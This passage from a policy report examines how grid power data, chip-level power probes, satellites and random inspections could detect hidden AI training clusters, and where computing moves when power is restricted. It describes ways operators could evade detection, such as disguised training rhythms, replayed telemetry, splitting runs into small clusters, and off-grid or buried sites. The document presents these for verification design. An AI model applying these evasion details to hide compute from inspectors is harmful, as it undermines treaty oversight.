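Real training runs may also have slower steps than the tracker is designed to detect. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined records of three training jobs on 8 or 16 chips. Their steps took 10 to 16 seconds, while the tracker looks for steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The mismatch may matter less for the largest runs, because the power draw of one large job that Parshall cites varied mostly at 0.2 to 3 Hz, or once every 0.3 to 5 seconds. Inspectors could also search for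 slower steps, but they would have to analyze longer stretches of data.

Batteries and other equipment that smooth out a site's power swings could also weaken the signal. Inspectors might then have to put their meter between that equipment and the chips.

Finally, the tracker detects any regular load, whether or not it comes from training. Kimpson and colleagues tested more elaborate classifiers on five simulated loads that were not training, and each classifier misclassified all five as training at least 97% of the time. The loads included a repetitive program unrelated to AI, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and the power controller built into a chip. A site with permission to train small models would also set off alarms. An alarm therefore justifies asking the operator for its records, but not accusing it of breaking a rule.

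### Measuring closer to the chips

Researchers have tested this kind of detection on single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model, because updating needs a lot of memory traffic but little calculation.

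Gargiulo and Kulp also tested disguised training. Their improved classifier caught at least 99% of most kinds, but only 48–88% of the hardest kind. Adding a special rule raised that figure to at least 98%. These results are stronger evidence than the facility simulations because the measurements are real. But they come from one chip, and an inspector would need access to the inside of the servers, probably all the time. A follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), also used an H200.

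Chips already measure their own power use, and relying on those readings would be much cheaper than installing separate meters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp report that its accuracy averaged 98.2% but fell to 42.6% when training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. A more basic problem is that the operator's own software collects the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones. A company could still use the built-in readings to check its own customers, but a treaty inspector would want a separate meter.

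### Estimating how much computing took place

A rhythm can suggest that a site is training a model, but many rules depend on the size of the run. It would be convenient to calculate that from the energy used:

energy = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead

However, the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, which the operator controls and an outside meter can't measure. The same amount of electricity could therefore power a small number of energy-intensive operations or a large number of efficient ones.

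*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing this uncertainty allows, as a share of the most the machine could do in its declared number format. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit was 116%. It can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. That figure assumes every uncertainty favors the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice, but a cheater following a more realistic schedule could still hide at least 41%. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest assumptions.

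The 141,000 GB300 chips at the 300 MW site have a combined peak speed of about 3.5 × 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the A100 result applied to them, the site could hide 5.9% of that, or 2.1 × 10^19 operations per second, and complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about eight weeks. Inspectors enforcing a limit of that size would also have to check the operator's logs or the chips themselves.

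### Searching the grid for undeclared sites

Parshall asked how small a hidden cluster a country could find with data from its electricity grid. The smallest case has 16 H100 chips, because smaller clusters would not have to be registered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Nvidia's rating for an H100 server works out to about 1.3 kW per chip. Real jobs average about 80% of that, so 16 chips draw roughly 16 kW. Cooling adds about 60%, which brings the total at the utility's meter to 26 kW.

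An average American household uses about 1.2 kW, so the cluster needs as much electricity as about twenty households, around the clock. This would be obvious on a home's meter, so the search can concentrate on commercial and industrial customers.

About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States have an *average load* above 25 kW over the year, so average load alone leaves far too many possible training sites. *Load factor*, the average load divided by the peak, narrows the list. A shop that averages 26 kW and peaks at 52 kW has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical for a business, while a training cluster that averages 26 kW and peaks at 27 kW has a load factor of 0.96.

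Few buildings use power that steadily. Parshall looked at 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, and only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,100 buildings to check. The true number could well be higher, because the sample is mostly university and public buildings and probably has too few cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, which also run day and night. The data would be easy to get, since about 85% of American commercial meters already record energy use hourly or every 15 minutes.

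Some hidden loads bypass the meter. Utilities can find these with an *energy balance*, which compares the electricity entering part of the grid with the total recorded by the customer meters there. Suppose a line delivers 5,000 kW, its customers' meters add up to 4,800 kW, and the utility expects to lose 150 kW as heat in the wires. The remaining 50 kW is unexplained and could come from about two hidden clusters. On the California Institute of Technology's campus network, Parshall found that switching on a 26 kW load would cause a change five to seven times larger than typical background variation. Nobody has published a similar test on an ordinary utility line, which may have over a thousand customers whose meters report at slightly different times.

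Parshall also tried to detect the rhythm of training from farther up the grid. This sometimes worked, but the result depended heavily on how the cluster was wired, and false alarms were a serious problem. The United States has about 200,000 lines that carry power from substations to neighborhoods, so one false alarm a day on each would produce six million a month.

### What utilities have found before

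Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were around 4,000 growing sites, each using 20–40 kW. Theft fell by over 80% after the provincial utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters, analyzed their data and compared the meters' totals with measurements at about 9,000 points on the grid.

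The energy balance accounts for only part of the fall in theft. BC Hydro attributes the fall to its overall smart-meter program, and theft had been declining since 2012, before the utility began comparing whole lines in 2014 and 2015. BC Hydro also had a financial reason to look for the growers, because they were stealing. An AI cluster that pays its bills brings in revenue, so a utility would probably search for one only if a regulator required it.

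China's attempt to stop cryptocurrency mining is less encouraging. In June 2021 the authorities in Sichuan ordered mines to close, and the state-owned grid company helped identify them. By September, about 22% of the world's Bitcoin mining was still in China, according to data collected at the University of Cambridge. Mining is easier to move and restart than a large training run, but the episode shows that a government that controls the grid can still miss a lot of computing, at least at first.

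### How many inspections would it take?

A cluster that shares a larger business's electricity meter is harder to find. Parshall assumes that utility data would miss a cluster using less than a fifth of the site's electricity. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity for 16 chips to fall below that threshold, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random.

The number of visits depends on how many clusters there are. If a run uses S clusters among N possible sites, and inspectors visit k of the sites, the chance that they miss every cluster is about

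(1 − k ÷ N)^S

A run of 10^26 operations would need about 131 clusters of 16 chips to finish in two years, if its developer could make them work together. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit about 5,300 sites, or 2,650 a year. Parshall's estimates for other cases are:

| Size of run | Clusters of 16 chips | Inspections a year | If half of visits miss the cluster | If inspectors don't know the cluster size |
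|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 operations | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,750 |
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

Parshall compares these figures with the roughly 30,000 inspections a year by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and concludes that many scenarios would require inspections on a similar scale. Most cases are well below that number, though some for the smallest run are above it. The real burden could be about twice as high, because the simplest check of monthly energy use missed 17–26% of the clusters that the estimates assume utilities would catch.

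Larger training runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and each site gives inspectors another chance to detect the run. More sites also mean that more people, such as electricians and server technicians, know about the project and could report it.

Small runs are much harder to find by inspection. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10^24 operations, and two clusters of 16 chips could reach that in two years. By the same formula, inspectors would need about 91,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding one of the clusters. This limit is too low for random inspections to enforce, so the draft has to depend mainly on keeping chips out of private hands.

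All these estimates leave out sites that generate their own electricity. A fully off-grid cluster would not appear in a utility's records, so inspectors would have to look for its generators, fuel or chips.

### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more pessimistic about finding small sites. They divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: making sure monitored chips follow the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden capacity. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the amount of computing that a treaty has to control gets smaller.

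One analysis concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100 kW, the whole cluster fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10 MW limit comes from a single study of an image classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

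Even with that limit, satellites are useful for detecting the largest training runs. But they could miss a run of 10^26 operations, which can take less than 10 MW on Vera Rubin chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that power records have much the same weakness as satellite images. A steady load of 100 kW could belong to a supermarket, a telephone exchange or many other kinds of business. Parshall's figures suggest that load factor can exclude most of these, but they don't contradict Koopmanschap and Barten's point. Parshall's method produces a list of places to inspect, and it works only if inspectors can get into them. Power records and satellites tend to miss different sites. A data center in an ordinary-looking warehouse may still have an unusual electricity bill, and a site with its own generators may be visible from above.

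### Privacy of meter data

Records of electricity use can reveal when people are home and what a business does, so a national search for hidden chips would need limits. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who used a lot of electricity, to help them find cannabis growers. According to court filings that Parshall cites, the cutoff fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023. The lower cutoff averages 3.8 kW, only about three times what a typical household uses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over the practice.

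A search for AI clusters could be much narrower. A 25 kW cutoff would exclude almost every home, and Parshall notes that American law protects businesses less strictly than homes against searches. A utility could calculate average load and load factor itself and report only the customers that exceed both limits, without handing over anyone's full records. The Sacramento case suggests that a legislature should set the cutoff, because inspectors will want to lower it as chips become more efficient.

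The concern at declared sites is that power measurements could reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp list studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design of an AI model, and sometimes its trained values. A meter that takes two readings a second for a whole building should reveal far less than a probe that takes ten million a second on one chip. A company might therefore accept the slower meter first, or insist that a sealed device analyze the faster readings on site and report only the result. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides vet such devices beforehand.

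### Fitting power data into a treaty

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for treaties or ways to verify them. Five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden sites, and four include separate devices that check known chips from outside. Four would ban training above a specific limit of 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 operations. This thousandfold range affects what power data can contribute, because a run of 10^27 operations needs either a very large site or more than a thousand small ones.

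Chip records would have to come before power measurements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should track chips from the factory rather than rely on spotting secret data centers. They also thought it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a government was trying to cheat. The 2026 studies give some reason to be more hopeful, but none has tested the method at a real facility where a government's best engineers were trying to defeat it. It still makes sense, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, for inspectors to visit sites in person where technical checks aren't ready.

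Suppose a country about the size of the United States declares one million H100s, but sales records show that it received 1.1 million. Without those records, inspectors would not know how many chips to look for. Running the missing 100,000 chips would take about 160 MW, at 1.6 kW each. Satellites could spot them if they were all in one place, but they could also be split into clusters of 16 across 6,250 sites. If all of these sites were among Parshall's 235,000 candidates and inspectors never overlooked a cluster at a site they visited, about 110 random visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

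The gap in current records is larger than in this example. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They think better research could trace most of the rest, but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. A treaty would therefore need a thorough search at the start, even if it tracked every new chip.

At declared sites, inspectors would count the chips and then use power meters to check for changes between visits. They should measure the computers separately from the cooling. By Parshall's figures, 20,000 H100s could draw between 26 and 42 MW in total, depending on the cooling system, so a meter for the whole building could miss thousands of extra chips. If the faster meter detected a training rhythm at a site declared for inference only, inspectors would ask for the site's logs and re-run a sample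 of the work on computers that both sides trust.

The search for undeclared sites is harder to adapt to a treaty between rivals. Parshall assumes that the grid data is accurate, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company. But if the government itself is hiding the chips, it may also control the utilities and could falsify their records. Other countries would then have to install their own meters on its grid, which it might well refuse to allow, or rely on satellites, chip records and informants.

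## Predicting where computing goes when power is restricted

A government that can find every large data center still has to predict what developers will do when it refuses them power. Some will give up, while others will run the same chips somewhere else, perhaps beyond that government's reach. To judge whether a restriction reduces computing or only moves it:

1. Write down how many gigawatts the restriction blocks, and over what period.
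2. List the other ways to run the same chips: a different utility or state, generation on site, several smaller sites, another country, or orbit.
3. For each alternative, estimate the delay and the extra cost, and check whether the restricting government has legal power over it.
4. Assume the developer takes the fastest alternative it can afford, because idle chips cost far more than expensive electricity.
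5. Calculate what the restriction prevents:

computing prevented = capacity that never opens × the whole period + capacity that moves × the delay in moving

Suppose a state refuses a 300 MW site, and the developer opens it in the next state six months late. Over five years, the refusal prevents 150 megawatt-years of computing out of 1,500, or 10%. If the developer gives up instead, the same calculation gives 100%, but that may be too high. As long as chips are scarcer than power, another company will probably buy the chips the site would have used.

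### Other sites in the same country

New York's pause on data centers above 50 MW does not apply in Pennsylvania, and a developer that moves there keeps its customers, its staff and its access to chips. A single state can therefore protect its own grid but do little to limit the total amount of AI computing.

A national limit on the size of each site may not stop the largest training runs, which need the most power, because a developer can spread one run over several sites. In data parallelism, the sites share the work of each training step as chips in one building do. Each site uses its part of the data to calculate an adjustment to the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up), then exchanges the result with the others. This works over long distances if exchanging the adjustments takes much less time than calculating them.

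In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* set out a design for a 10 GW training run split across 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site is near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect them. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 chips and complete 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's training run.

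The design is for a model with 72 trillion parameters, and the timing works as follows:

- The run has 1.8 million steps, so each step can take about 4.8 seconds.
- The researchers allow a quarter of a second for each exchange, which lengthens the run by at most 5%, or five days.
- Signals need 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fiber.
- At 16 bits each, 72 trillion parameters come to about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A link that carries 6 × 10^15 bits a second sends them in about 190 milliseconds.

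The exchange therefore takes roughly 220 milliseconds, just within the limit. Each link would have to carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable. Even so, the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centers. The server racks would cost another $150 billion.

The researchers still expect companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Long links add points of failure, and a project in many states needs many sets of permits. Future training methods might also need more communication than the links can carry. But even if utilities refuse to serve the largest sites, the researchers do not expect AI's growth to slow much.

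Developers had already used parts of this approach. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data center buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, saying Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centers. By December 2025, Microsoft, Google and others were building linked gigawatt-scale sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

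Developers rarely disclose where they train, but the mostly indirect evidence from 2026 suggests that they have not yet needed long-distance training to get enough power. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 already has more than half of that, and the single-site record is still growing fast. China may be further along with long-distance networks. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's article, describes a network that links 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single site. A large training run would need to confirm that figure.

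A size limit would therefore change how the industry spreads its computing across sites more than it would change the total. Splitting a run across sites would not necessarily hide it from regulators, though. In Epoch AI's design, each site needs two links of 6 × 10^15 bits a second. To have enough network ports for them, a site would need more than 400 server racks, or about 80 MW, which is above the thresholds in both New York (50 MW) and Texas (75 MW). Smaller models, or methods that exchange data less often, would allow smaller sites. A rule aimed at large runs should therefore count together all the sites that a developer uses for one run.

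### Which countries have enough electricity

AI computing can move abroad on a large scale only if other countries' grids can power it. Epoch AI compared average electricity generation in five countries in 2024 with 30 GW, about what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. The last column gives the equivalent result for one large site.

| Country | 30 GW as a share of average generation | 1 GW as a share |
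|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| United States | 5% | 0.2% |
| Japan | 25% | 0.8% |
| France | 50% | 1.7% |
| Britain | 90% | 3% |

Of these five, only China and the United States could host an industry of this size without hugely expanding their power supply. The comparison does not measure how much power is spare or how soon a site could connect.

Grid size is much less of an obstacle to a single training run. All five countries could supply 1 GW, and training a leading 2026 model takes about 300 MW of current chips for 100 days. A restriction might therefore fail if it pushed just one determined developer abroad, even if the rest of the industry had nowhere to go.

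### The Gulf campuses and the 2026 war

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan to host American AI outside the United States. The UAE–US AI Campus, announced in May 2025, was to occupy about 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi and reach 5 GW. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the first phase, Stargate UAE, will have 1 GW of capacity and cost $30 billion, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The whole campus would need about three times as much power as Colossus 2.

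The UAE can provide the land and power, but it depends on the United States for chips. In return for access, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. That many chips need only about 74 MW, so at that stage export approvals limited the campus more than electricity did.

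The department loosened the conditions on July 10, 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license. All other buyers in the UAE still need one. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The two Emirati companies must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status. These conditions concern who gets the chips and where they might go next, and do not require anyone to test the models.

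Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find it unclear in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* what the United States got in return. Combs (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that the Commerce Department finalized another AI export rule in November, so the terms may have changed since.

War has made the Gulf a riskier alternative. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a possible target.

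Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering air defenses, extra backup power and cooling, and building some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June also expected large companies to stay.

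The redesign would make the sites harder to oversee as well as harder to bomb. Satellites can easily find a 5 GW campus in the desert, but might miss a data center in a mountain if its cooling equipment is hidden too. More backup power would also let the computers run longer after a utility disconnected them.

For now, an American restriction on power could push some projects to the Gulf, because Amazon or xAI could ship chips to a UAE subsidiary without a license. But the same government could require licenses again.

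### China has the power but not the chips

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and its grid could easily support a much larger AI industry. The country's largest shortage is of advanced chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates this. Satellite images show that workers began clearing the land in October 2023 and that the first building was operating by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August 2026 the site had 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

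In early November 2026, Epoch AI estimated Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. After Colossus 2 expanded that month, the share fell to about 5.5%. Horinger also has less computing capacity per megawatt, about 480 H100-equivalents compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. To match Colossus 2 at that efficiency, Huawei would need about 3.1 GW of IT power. China could spare that electricity, which is only about a quarter of a percent of its average generation, but Huawei would also need another 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

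Huawei is unlikely to make enough chips soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes Huawei's output will grow very fast, to four million AI chips in 2027, but still finds that the combined computing power of its chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Export controls on chipmaking equipment have kept Huawei's main manufacturer at an older process, while Nvidia's chips keep improving.

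The other limit is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of this memory would raise that to only about 11%.

China has sources of chips besides Huawei. In 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Smugglers have also supplied Chinese buyers, and KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* mentions routes through Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. Chinese developers have good reason to want these chips because the software for Chinese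 ones is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

An American developer that lost its power connection could not simply move to China, because its chips would need export licenses. The risk to the United States is that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones waited.

### Computing in orbit

A satellite in the right orbit has sunlight almost all the time and needs no utility or zoning approval. Companies are seriously pursuing computing in orbit, but the hardware there is still experimental.

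SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On January 30, 2026, it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to launch up to a million satellites as data centers (FCC, 2026). The agency approved the system, called Starmind, on November 25. The deadlines are one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX may well move faster, but it has warned investors that the technology is unproven and might never be commercially viable (Via Satellite, 2026).

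Others have put a few chips into space:

- Google launched a prototype satellite on October 1, 2026, as Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, announced. It carries four of Google's AI chips and will measure how they withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*.
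- Starcloud, an American startup, launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and trained a language model on it the next month. *Space-based AI data centers drive global competition* reports that the company has since proposed up to 88,000 satellites.
- Chinese satellites run two models with 8 billion parameters each. One surveyed 189 square kilometers of northwest China and identified bridges and stadiums under heavy snow, according to Energy Daily. A Chinese state-backed plan for 2026–2030 calls for gigawatt-scale computing in space, as China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* reports.

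A computing satellite needs a lot of surface area for both power and cooling. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so a panel that converts 30% of it produces about 400 watts per square meter. A vacuum carries no heat away, so the satellite has to radiate all its heat. A flat radiator at 60°C emits roughly 1,250 watts per square meter from its two faces combined, before subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth.

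A satellite with one 100 kW rack would therefore need about 250 square meters of panels and at least 80 square meters of radiator. SpaceX's planned satellites would have room for both, since they measure 70–75 meters (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). But matching the 1.25 GW of computers at Colossus 2 would take about 12,500 of the 100 kW satellites. Engineers would also have to protect the chips from radiation, and could not easily replace one that failed. Inference would be easier to move to orbit than a large training run, because training would require all the satellites to exchange huge amounts of data every few seconds.

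An American company that moved its computing to orbit would still be subject to American law. The Federal Aviation Administration approves its launches, the FCC approves its radio frequencies, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires the government to authorize and supervise its activities in space. But neither agency regulates what the chips compute. The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. Its control over radio is also of limited use, because Starmind would communicate mainly by laser and use radio only for backup and emergencies, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

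A government could see the satellites and count the launches, but it could not send an inspector or cut the power, so it would have to rely on the operator to obey an order. If power is restricted in the next few years, computing capacity in orbit will be too small and too slow to expand to replace much computing on the ground.

### Restrictions by one country, by allies and by nearly everyone

For an American restriction on new data center power, the alternatives compare roughly like this:

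| Alternative | Delay | Extra cost | How the US government could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another state | Months to several years | Usually small | Federal law |
| On-site gas | Up to five years or more for new turbines | 8–11% of a site's annual cost | A rule that covers all data centers, however they get power |
| Several linked sites | Depends on the slowest site | Under 1% of construction cost for the network | A rule that adds the sites together |
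| The Gulf | First 200 MW due in 2026, the rest uncertain | Protection against attack | Chip export rules |
| China | Long, unless developers get foreign chips | Less efficient chips and weaker software | Chip and equipment export rules |
| Orbit | Probably the 2030s for large systems | Unknown | Launch and radio licenses, or a new law |

#### One country acting alone

Suppose the United States blocks 15 GW of new data centers for five years, about half of what the memory supply allows the world to build in one year. If 5 GW opens abroad after two years and the other 10 GW never opens, the restriction prevents 60 of the 75 gigawatt-years of computing, or 80%. If 12 GW opens abroad after one year, it prevents 27 gigawatt-years, or 36%. The first case is more likely if the government also blocks chip exports, and the second if it lets companies export the chips freely.

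Critics of restrictions argue that they would let rivals take the lead. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar argument in The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race*, saying that President Biden's limits on chip exports would have given China "a much freer hand to compete globally". A freeze on power at home would hurt American developers more than limits on their chip suppliers' sales. China could also improve its own chips during the freeze. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong post, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when American power shortages might get worse and China might have mastered the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

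The American lead over China is large enough that a short pause would probably not end it. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today. Other Chinese sites may be larger, and better training methods could make up for some of the missing chips, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of China's position. A pause would be much riskier if it lasted five years or more, or if Nvidia sold China the chips that American sites could not use.

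#### Allies acting together

The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, fast memory and chipmaking equipment. If they agreed on common rules and sold chips only to countries that followed them, a developer could not escape the rules by moving to Japan or the Gulf. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the Gulf states can get high-end chips at scale only from the United States, so Washington could demand concessions in return. Requiring data centers to accept inspections would be a natural extension.

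The main leak would then be China's own production, estimated above at about 1–2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027 and 2028, plus smuggling and the chips China already has. This suggests that allied control of chips could limit the leak for the next few years, though the estimates assume the controls hold.

US chip controls might not hold. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* describes the agency that enforces them as understaffed and underfunded. The Trump administration has also argued that blanket restrictions could push allies toward Chinese suppliers. That threat is weak while Huawei can't make enough chips for China, but it would grow with Huawei's output. The allies would also have to give up sales and growth for years, and each would be tempted to ask for an exemption like the one the UAE received.

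#### Nearly universal rules

If China joined, both sides could slow down without giving the other the lead. Developers would have no large country to move to. The remaining problem would be cheating, by companies or by governments that hid chips from inspectors.

A few countries could stay outside such an agreement without ruining it. Most countries lack the electricity for tens of gigawatts of AI, and no holdout could get large numbers of advanced chips if the main producers had all joined. But almost any industrial country could power a single site of a few hundred megawatts. Members would still have to track chips, because 150,000 of them shipped to one holdout could be enough to train a leading model.
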